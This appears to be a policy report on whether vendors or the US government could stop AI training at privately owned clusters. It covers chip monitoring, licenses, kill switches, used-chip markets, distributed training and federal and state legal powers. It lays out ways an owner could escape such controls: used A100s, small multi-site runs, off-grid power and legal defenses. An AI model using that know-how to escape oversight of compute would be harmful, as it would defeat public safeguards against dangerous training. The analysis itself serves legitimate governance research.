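With a fifth of its chips gone, the cluster would need about 112 days for a training run that used to take 90. A boycott that started just after a run began would delay that run much less. The run would finish half a day late if the cluster lost 4% of its chips a year, and about eight days late if it lost 46%.

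Spares would postpone the decline. The operators in *DumpsterCluster* kept 10% extra capacity. The same margin would cost about $62 million for the Blackwell version of the reference cluster. It would cover all losses for more than two years at an annual loss rate of 4%, but for less than five months at 22%.

The formula leaves out some complications. Old chips may fail more often than new ones, and a failed chip can put the rest of its server out of use until technicians move the working parts to other servers. Moving parts is harder in some newer systems, such as Nvidia's GB200, where two GPUs share a board with a processor. An owner that can't repair the board may lose both GPUs.

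At the middle estimate, a vendor boycott would take about five years to slow the reference cluster noticeably, and even with very poor hardware and no repairs it would take four to eleven months. A developer trying to stay at the frontier would feel the effects sooner, because the vendors would also refuse to sell it new chips while its competitors expanded. A developer that only wanted to keep using a finished model could do so for years.

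### Vendors that withdrew under sanctions

The closest real case of an owner losing vendor support involves chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted American support for advanced chip factories in China. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research then pulled their staff out of the Chinese memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and stopped supporting machines they had already installed. YMTC kept producing and has since introduced more advanced memory. Chipmaking machines need more frequent expert maintenance than servers, so if YMTC could manage without its vendors' engineers, the owner of an AI cluster probably could too.

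Nvidia and Intel both withdrew from Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but neither withdrawal switched off the chips already there. Nvidia stopped selling in Russia and later closed its operations in the country. Intel blocked Russian users from downloading drivers but restored access by January 2023, saying that driver updates were part of its warranty obligations.

Congress may soon restrict servicing again. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act would require companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators had softened this from an outright ban. The act covers chipmaking machines, so it would affect Chinese AI developers only indirectly, by making it harder for chipmakers such as Huawei's suppliers to maintain production.

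### Location verification

Governments and chipmakers are also developing ways to monitor chips after a sale. One of these, location verification, shows roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away.

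The method works on existing hardware, and developers have demonstrated it on H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). But it isn't very precise, because real networks add delays of their own. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

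Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, collects more than location. According to Converge Digest, a program on each server sends data on the GPUs' usage, power draw, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. It also uses cryptography to check that the chips and their software are genuine. Nvidia could probably recognize a large training run from this data, because thousands of chips would be busy at once, but it probably couldn't tell which model the developer was training.

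On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Customers can use the records to prove to Commerce Department auditors where their chips are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress, and about a week after Nvidia's board had reinstated him as chief executive.

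Nvidia gave no start date. The tool so far monitors just over 100,000 GPUs, about 5% of the number Nvidia sells in a quarter, by the earlier estimate of its output. The requirement applies to companies that rent out chips, so it doesn't cover a developer that uses its own cluster.

Nvidia enforces such requirements mainly through its control of future sales. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server maker with customers in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if doing so helped get its orders approved. An owner that doesn't plan to buy more chips has no such reason to cooperate.

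### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement instead of a condition of sale. *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT*, a version from August 2025 posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying the location of advanced chips before companies export them or transfer them within a foreign country. It allows inspectors to visit the site, an American company that controls the chips to certify that it still has them all, or a trusted server to measure the delay in the chips' replies. The bill therefore doesn't necessarily require anything new inside the chip.

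The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the strictest method is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Foster's account fits the H100 demonstrations and Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require its own tool.

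The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026:

- On March 26, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to China.
- In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).
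- On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has done every year for more than half a century.

The act would make it harder to build a secret cluster from smuggled chips, but it would do little about a cluster that its owner runs openly. Its requirement doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. For chips abroad, a location report would only give officials grounds to act, and they would still need a way to stop the work, such as an order to the owner.

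### Chips with expiring licenses

An expiring operating license could stop the work directly. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid license, a digital file signed by the chipmaker or a regulator. The owner would apply for a new license before the old one expired. If the issuer refused, the chip would slow down or stop at expiry. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed such licenses for AI chips in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

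The length of the license would determine how quickly a refusal to renew it took effect. With 90-day licenses, the issuer could stop a cluster after 45 days on average, and an owner could complete a 90-day run without a renewal only if it started on the day a license began. With one-week licenses, the issuer could stop almost any run. It could do this without going through a software account or cloud provider, so an owned cluster would be nearly as exposed to a cutoff as a rented one.

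Nvidia's program for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines already works this way, reducing performance for users without a valid license, but large training clusters don't need that program. Building the check into the chip would be a much larger step, and the Chip Security Act doesn't call for it. It would take years to have much effect, because millions of chips already in use lack the check.

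### Kill switches and the security objection

In summer 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that officials worried about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the regulator also accused Nvidia of building in kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely.

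Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese, states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Later that year, Nvidia gave a similar assurance about its new location software, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes market news.

The denial is plausible, because Nvidia would lose much of its foreign business if anyone found a hidden switch. Outsiders can't fully verify it, however, since Nvidia doesn't publish its complete chip designs or firmware. Nvidia has also limited its products for particular work before, as in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, though it announced that restriction.

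Nvidia's main argument against kill switches is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, so an attacker who gained access to it could disable many chips at once. In the blog post, Nvidia points out that GPUs also run in medical scanners and air traffic systems. It compares a kill switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from 1993 that gave the American government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip's design, and the project failed.

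Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that a location check is much more limited. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, argues that checks based on response times protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This is a good answer about location, because the check reveals which chip replied and roughly where it is, but gives the server no access to the owner's data and no control over the chip. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence, which collects considerably more, also makes it harder for the company to object to the simpler check.

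The answer doesn't work for expiring licenses, because they require the central control that Nvidia warns about. Whoever held the signing key could stop every licensed chip by refusing renewals, and a thief who copied it could issue licenses to anyone. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several organizations to approve each decision, slowing chips instead of stopping them, and exempting chips in hospitals and other essential services. Foreign buyers would still depend on the American government for permission to use hardware they had paid for. China's reaction to a mere suspicion about the H20 suggests that many would look for another supplier.

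## Second-hand and older chips as a route for smaller actors

A developer that can't get new chips from Nvidia can buy used ones. The most common are the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Used chips are easier to get than new ones, but in 2026 they were not cheap for their computing power. They suit a smaller training run, or running an existing model, better than they suit the reference cluster.

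### Who sells used chips

Most used chips come from hyperscalers replacing older hardware, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Specialist firms buy the servers, erase the data, test the parts and resell them. Companies that close AI projects and some bitcoin miners also sell used chips. The main buyers are neoclouds, followed by smaller businesses and research institutions. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells AI hardware, and so has an interest in presenting the market as mature.

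Buyers usually want complete eight-chip servers, which sell about four times as fast as single cards, according to *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) by Barkr, a firm that values collateral for lenders. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that one marketplace has had requests for larger lots, from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, but doesn't give the number of completed sales.

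Many owners would rather keep their chips than sell them. According to CoreWeave filings cited by Barkr, customers rebooked H100s as soon as earlier contracts expired. Microsoft rented out V100s, the generation before the A100, until September 2025, about seven and a half years after their launch. If Microsoft keeps its A100s for as long, it will have them until late 2027, so the largest wave of used A100s may still be to come.

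### What they cost

Barkr has the best price evidence, because it uses completed sales as well as listings and gives lenders a warranty on its valuations. Its index of used GPU prices, set at 100 in July 2024, fell back to 105.5 in December 2025 and then rose to a record 118.2 in March 2026. About two-thirds of that rise came in March.

The hourly rental price of an H100, by contrast, peaked near $8 in early 2024 and had fallen by 60% to 70% by early 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the shortage of newer chips then pushed the price back up, by 22% in a month to $3.28 in September. The surplus of unsold servers in late November may since have reversed some of these increases.

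The memory shortage affects used servers too, because some need new memory or storage before they can be used again. Philpot reports that both became much more expensive from late 2025.

The next table converts prices into dollars per H100e. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 0.31 H100e.

| Chip | Price per chip | Kind of price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, used | $10,000–15,000 | Lender's valuation | $32,000–48,000 |
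| H100, used | $25,000–30,000 | Lender's valuation | $25,000–30,000 |
| H100, refurbished, in a server | $30,750 | Median asking price | $30,750 |
| B300 (Blackwell), new, in a server | $68,035 | Median asking price | $27,000 |
| Blackwell, new, in bulk | $48,000 | Nvidia's figure per gigawatt | $19,000 |

The two asking prices come from Hashrate Index's *Announcement*, published around September. By these figures, a used A100 costs the most per unit of computing power, and a large buyer with access to new Blackwell chips pays the least. Used prices are high partly because most buyers want to run models, which depends heavily on memory. Barkr finds that prices follow a chip's memory more closely than its speed.

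Other sources give much lower prices for the A100. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), by the dealer Standard Mobile Company, gives $2,800 to $4,500, and *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) repeats an online comment that 40-gigabyte cards sell for $2,000 to $4,000. Individual cards may well sell at these prices, but a buyer who needs thousands of tested chips in working servers would probably have to pay more, though perhaps less than Barkr's range.

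### Prices in China

Export controls removed China as a legal buyer of advanced used chips, which lowers what a lender elsewhere can recover in a forced sale. They have also raised prices inside China. A100 servers there tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). In November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price.

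The 1,625 eight-chip servers in a Blackwell version of the reference cluster would cost $5.5 billion at $3.4 million each, compared with about $900 million at American asking prices. Only a very rich buyer could therefore get a cluster through illegal resale. The total trade is hard to measure. If the 100,000 or more chips that smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2024 were all A100s, they would make up one reference cluster instead of three.

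### How many older chips there are

The A100 was Nvidia's main AI chip from mid-2020 until early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 of them in the first quarter of 2022, with a range of 113,000 to 191,000. Ten quarters at that rate would come to about 1.5 million chips, and the true total is probably between 1 million and 2 million.

A separate estimate supports a figure of this size. The Next Platform guessed that Nvidia sold about 62,000 GPUs, mostly A100s, in its own DGX servers in the year to January 2023, and that these servers brought in a fifth of its combined revenue from DGX servers and boards sold to other server makers. If the price per chip was the same for both, Nvidia sold 310,000 GPUs in total. The boards cost less per chip than complete servers, so the real number was higher and may have been close to Epoch's annual rate of 590,000.

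Many of these chips still work. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years, but researchers cite the A100 as often as they did a year ago. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 citations for it, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together.

There are more H100s. The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold half a million AI chips in one quarter of 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion*. At that rate, Nvidia would sell about 4 million in two years, most of them H100s or closely related chips.

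How many are resold each year is much less clear. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but gives no method. At an average of $10,000 to $20,000 per chip, that would be 105,000 to 210,000 chips a year. If owners sold a tenth of the surviving A100s each year, that alone would supply a little over 100,000 chips. Annual sales of 100,000 to 300,000 used A100s and H100s are therefore plausible, but this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

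### The reference cluster in A100s

At 40% MFU, one A100 performs

3.12 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 9.7 × 10^20 operations

in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 103,000 A100s. At Barkr's prices they would cost $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion, and at $4,000 each about $410 million. The 32,000 used H100s would cost $800 million to $960 million, while new Blackwell systems for the same run cost about $625 million including the network.

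Power draw depends on the type of server. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured average of 4.2 kilowatts for Nvidia's standard server with eight A100s. If cooling and other equipment add 25%, 103,000 chips would draw about 68 megawatts, compared with 48 for the H100 version and 25 for Blackwell. The measurement was taken while training an image model, so training a language model might draw more.

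The real number of chips would also be higher than 103,000, for several reasons:

- **Slower links.** A100s exchange data more slowly than newer chips, so they spend more time waiting for each other.
- **Less memory.** Many A100s have 40 gigabytes, half as much as an H100. The owner has to divide a large model among more chips, which then have more data to exchange.
- **More failures.** At the failure rates Meta and Lablup recorded, a job on 103,000 chips would stop every 18 to 50 minutes. Used chips may be worse, and a buyer often can't check how hard the last owner ran them.
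- **No 8-bit training format.** A100s lack the number format that roughly doubles an H100's training speed.

If MFU fell to 30% and the cluster did useful work only 80% of the time, the run would need about 172,000 A100s and more than 110 megawatts of power. The market probably supplies fewer used A100s than that in a year, and a buyer trying to buy that many would drive up the price.

A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold that Anthropic recommends, is much more practical. It needs about 10,300 A100s under the original assumptions, or 17,000 under the worse ones. The 10,300 chips would cost between $41 million and $155 million and draw about 7 megawatts. An order of that size is also within the range of requests that Compute Exchange describes.

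### The High-Flyer and DeepSeek cluster

A mid-sized company has already run a cluster like this. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded the AI developer DeepSeek, built Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021 with 10,000 new A100s. An and colleagues report that it cost about half as much to build as a cluster of Nvidia's standard servers and used just over 3 megawatts of power.

The savings came from simpler hardware. High-Flyer used A100s on ordinary plug-in cards and gave each server one network connection instead of nine. This reduced the number of network switches from 1,320 to 122. The cards reached about 83% of the standard version's speed in basic calculations.

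The engineers partly made up for the slow connections by writing a communication library that adds up results on each server's CPU, leaving the GPUs free to keep calculating. They later linked the GPUs in pairs because language models needed faster data exchange. Even so, training efficiency for a 16-billion-parameter model fell from 93% on 320 GPUs to 76% on 640.

The pair links were also a weak point, accounting for 43% of the GPU errors the operators recorded in a year. The chips' own checks missed some memory errors, which spoiled training runs. The software saved a checkpoint every five minutes, so the operators lost little work in a crash. An and colleagues credit the software to several dozen in-house developers, more specialists than the reference cluster would need with good vendor support.

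Assuming standard A100s run at 40% MFU and High-Flyer's cards are a sixth slower, Fire-Flyer 2 could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 110 days. DeepSeek trained several of its early language models on the cluster, but used about 2,000 newer H800 chips for V3, the model that made the company well known in late 2024.

High-Flyer bought its chips before the United States restricted A100 sales to China in 2022 and kept using them afterwards. No cloud provider could have withdrawn them. However, High-Flyer bought its A100s new and in bulk, so its experience is better evidence for what 10,000 older chips can do than for how easily a buyer could collect them today.

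### How better algorithms shrink the cluster

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the amount needed falls about sixfold each year. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests, and related ability to training by the formula

C = k log F + b,

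where C is a model's ability, F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the operations needed for the same ability fall by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives 5.9.

After a year at that rate, about 5,400 H100s could train a model as capable as one that needs 32,000 today. The table also shows slower rates and the equivalent numbers of A100s.

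| Annual gain | H100s after 1 year | H100s after 2 years | A100s after 1 year | A100s after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16,000 | 8,000 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Threefold | 10,700 | 3,600 | 34,000 | 11,400 |
| Sixfold | 5,400 | 900 | 17,000 | 2,900 |

A cluster with 10,000 A100s could match today's 10^26-operation model after about 16 months at the sixfold rate, or just over two years at the threefold rate.

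The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 implies a fourfold annual gain and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

Earlier estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses three. The second paper also says that computing power per dollar grows by about 1.3 times a year, and concludes that regulators would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to detect the same capability.

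A common reply is that the largest developers use the same improvements and also buy more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain from better methods, that would be a thirtyfold increase each year, while the owner of a fixed cluster gets only the sixfold gain.

This is a good reply to the worry that a small developer will overtake the leaders, but a weaker one to worries about a specific dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because that ability doesn't become harmless when better models appear. The delay still gives governments and companies time to prepare defenses.

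A newcomer can't count on the full gain, either, because leading developers keep many of their methods secret and the improvements may reach others late. But a newcomer can train on a stronger model's outputs, a shortcut that Ho and colleagues left out of their estimate.

### Running or adapting an existing model

A developer doesn't need to train a model if its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are already available. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own chips. Some companies publish their weights, and others could have theirs stolen.

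Memory sets the minimum number of chips for running a model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 2 terabytes of memory, or at least 25 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing the model to 4 bits per weight usually reduces its quality somewhat, but it then takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight such chips. At Barkr's prices, the eight chips cost $80,000 to $120,000. The model would run slowly and serve few users, but a small company or a criminal group could afford this setup.

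Adapting a model also takes little hardware with a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Philpot considers one 40-gigabyte A100 suitable for adapting models with 7 billion to 13 billion weights this way, and one 80-gigabyte A100 for models with up to 65 billion. Retraining all the weights takes far more memory, about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights would need at least 14 of the 80-gigabyte chips.

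More ambitious changes, such as long reinforcement learning to improve a model's hacking skills, need more computing power. But even if this took 1% of the computation in a 10^26-operation run, about 1,000 A100s could do it in 90 days. At a rough guess, a hundred times as many buyers could find 1,000 used chips as could find the 103,000 needed to do the full run in that time, and most of them would never need a cloud provider.

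### Spreading a run over several small sites

A developer without a large building could split its chips among several small ones. Ten sites with 10,300 A100s each would need about 7 megawatts apiece, which many industrial buildings can get without a new power line.

The difficulty is communication between sites. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step. For a model with 500 billion weights, each site would have to send about 1 terabyte per step, which takes 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips would be idle almost 90% of the time.

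The sites can instead train separately for many steps and combine their results occasionally, as in DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. If the sites exchanged results every 500 steps, communication would take less than 2% of the time in this example. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the run may need more operations to reach the same ability. The size of this penalty at 10^26 operations is uncertain.

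Fire-Flyer 2 offers limited support for the idea. Its network has two zones joined by few links, and An and colleagues arranged the work so that only one pair of servers communicated across the zones, which let a job use the whole cluster efficiently. But both zones shared one fast network, and SpaceX reportedly had trouble training across campuses only about 10 miles apart.

Using several small sites also takes more people. Keeping repair technicians on duty at all times would require 100 to 150 technicians across ten sites, compared with 10 to 15 at a single site. The owner could avoid hiring most of them by letting broken servers wait for repair, though this would slow the run.

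Separate sites are better suited to reinforcement learning. Much of that work is running copies of a model on practice problems and scoring the answers, which each site can do with little contact with the others. The same applies to serving a finished model.

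## Legal powers to halt AI work at a privately owned data center

No federal law clearly lets the US government stop an American company from training a model on its own computers because the model is dangerous. Several laws let officials stop a company for other reasons, such as a foreign stake in its property, a transfer of technology to foreigners, or air pollution. To halt a training run at an owned cluster, officials would have to show that one of these laws applies, and the owner could challenge them in court.

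### Federal powers over an owner

| Power | Who may use it | Trigger | Reach over an American owner | Speed | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President, usually through the Treasury or Commerce | Declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Only property with a foreign interest | Same day | Suit in federal court |
| Defense Production Act | President, through several departments | Shortage of something needed for national defense | Yes | Days to weeks | Suit in federal court |
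| Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or threat of war for wired networks, wider emergencies for radio | Communication facilities only | Same day | Suit, or claim for compensation |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Risk from a transfer to foreigners | Only dealings with foreigners, including employees | Same day | Suit on narrow grounds |
| Injunction | Judge, at the request of a government or private party | Likely violation of an existing law | Yes | Hours to weeks | Appeal |

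The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 comes closest to letting the US government order a privately owned data center to stop AI work. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can prohibit the use of any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury reads "interest" to include almost any stake, direct or indirect, and courts have mostly accepted that reading.

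Many frontier developers would find it hard to prove they have no foreign interest. Singapore's GIC, for example, is due to own part of the venture that will build some of Anthropic's data centers. A developer that had only American investors and had bought its cluster with cash would have a much better defense.

An owner could also argue that a model is information. Congress has barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers a model's weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in Learning Resources v. Trump that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The ruling did not change the power to freeze property, but an owner could cite it as a sign that the justices won't find major new powers in the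 act's general wording.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 doesn't require a foreign interest. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department's rules under the act mention directives that prohibit the use of particular facilities. But officials may allocate only what is too scarce to meet defense needs. They could therefore displace a training run by filling a cluster with military work, but they would struggle to justify leaving the chips idle.

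The penalty for disobeying such an order is also small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Most of the act's powers are temporary. Congress extended them in 2018 to September 30, 2025, so any later order depends on another renewal.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communication facilities. For wired networks, the president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war. An order could cut a cluster's outside links, but that alone would not stop a training run. The government might argue that the cables between the chips are also a communication facility, but that reading of the law would be new and doubtful.

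A court can issue an injunction against any owner within its jurisdiction. In an urgent case, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order of up to 14 days within hours, without first hearing from the owner, and can normally extend it once. But the government needs a legal claim, and training a dangerous model breaks no general law. The government would have a claim if, for example, the developer had stolen another company's weights. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railroad strike because the strike obstructed the mail and interstate commerce. Government lawyers could cite that case against a model that was already attacking infrastructure, but much less easily against one still in training.

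Governors may have a simpler way to halt AI work in an emergency. Texas law lets the governor commandeer private property to cope with a disaster, subject to compensation, and its definition of a disaster includes a cybersecurity event. California's governor has a similar power during a declared emergency. No governor is known to have used such a power to stop a data center.

### The limit from the steel seizure case

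A president could also order a stop without relying on any statute, but the order would probably not survive in court under Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman had his commerce secretary take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

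Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had rejected a seizure power when it wrote a 1947 labor law. An order to stop a training run would probably fall in the uncertain middle category, since Congress has neither granted nor forbidden that power. If Congress voted down such a power, the president's case would weaken.

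Truman held the steel mills for most of the 55 days between his 1952 seizure order and the Supreme Court ruling against it. A judge blocked the seizure in late April, but an appeals court suspended that decision the next day. The companies obeyed under protest while they sued. If an AI developer also obeyed while it sued, an order that courts later found illegal could still interrupt a 90-day training run for almost two months.

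### Cutting off the electricity

Emergency powers over electricity are mostly designed to maintain supply. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order companies to generate or deliver electricity during a war or a shortage. Since 2025, the Energy Department has used this power repeatedly to keep old power plants open. During a winter storm in January 2026, it also let grid operators have data centers use their backup generators, which takes a data center off the grid but leaves its computers running.

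A 2015 amendment, section 215A, is slightly closer to a shutdown power. If the president declares that an attack or a solar storm threatens the grid, the secretary can issue orders to owners, operators and users of critical electrical equipment. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. A cyberattack by an AI system might qualify as such an attack, but the order would have to protect the grid.

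Texas has the most direct disconnection law. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies to users that need at least 75 megawatts, a threshold the reference cluster falls below. Users covered by the law that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. Those orders respond to power shortages, not to what the computers are doing. At other times, a utility can usually disconnect a customer only for reasons in its approved terms of service, such as unpaid bills or unsafe equipment.

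Cutting grid power would not stop an off-grid site that generates its own electricity. The site would still need fuel, and natural gas is hard to store in quantity. If the gas supply stopped, the generators would stop within minutes unless they could switch to another fuel. Running the 48-megawatt reference cluster on diesel would take about 80,000 gallons a day, or roughly 11 tanker trucks. Officials could easily turn the trucks back at the gate if they had a legal basis.

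A legal basis for cutting off the gas is again hard to find. An interstate pipeline company generally needs FERC's approval to abandon service to a customer. The president can redirect gas in a severe shortage, and pipeline safety officials can close a dangerous line, but neither power covers a dangerous computation.

Generators that burn fuel also need air permits. The Environmental Protection Agency can go to court at once, or issue an order lasting up to 60 days, but only if the pollution itself presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to the public. State regulators can revoke a permit for violations, but usually only after a hearing. xAI's disputes over its turbines in Memphis and Southaven ran for months without a shutdown.

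### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government took two major actions against Anthropic in 2026, but neither was an order to stop training. In the first, the Pentagon used its power as a customer. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

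In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again on August 27. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her finding that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a potential saboteur. In September, a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

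But the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by 2–1 on September 25. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that the court had refused to suspend it in April. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Restrictions built into Claude had also stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested.

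The 2018 law behind this designation normally requires an agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but the agency can delay both if the need is urgent. The supplier has 60 days to challenge the designation and can do so only in the D.C. Circuit. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

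Whatever the court decides, the designation has little bearing on an owned cluster. The 2018 law lets an agency refuse a supplier's products and bar its contractors from using them in their work for the agency. It gives the agency no control over how the supplier uses its own computers. Anthropic still released Fable 5 in June, about four months after the dispute became public. Such a designation would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government.

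### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The second action took Anthropic's best models offline within a day. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, after the government tested it and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

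Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day.

The Commerce Department often sends private letters like this one, usually to stop chip exports to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. The department also issued it quickly. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

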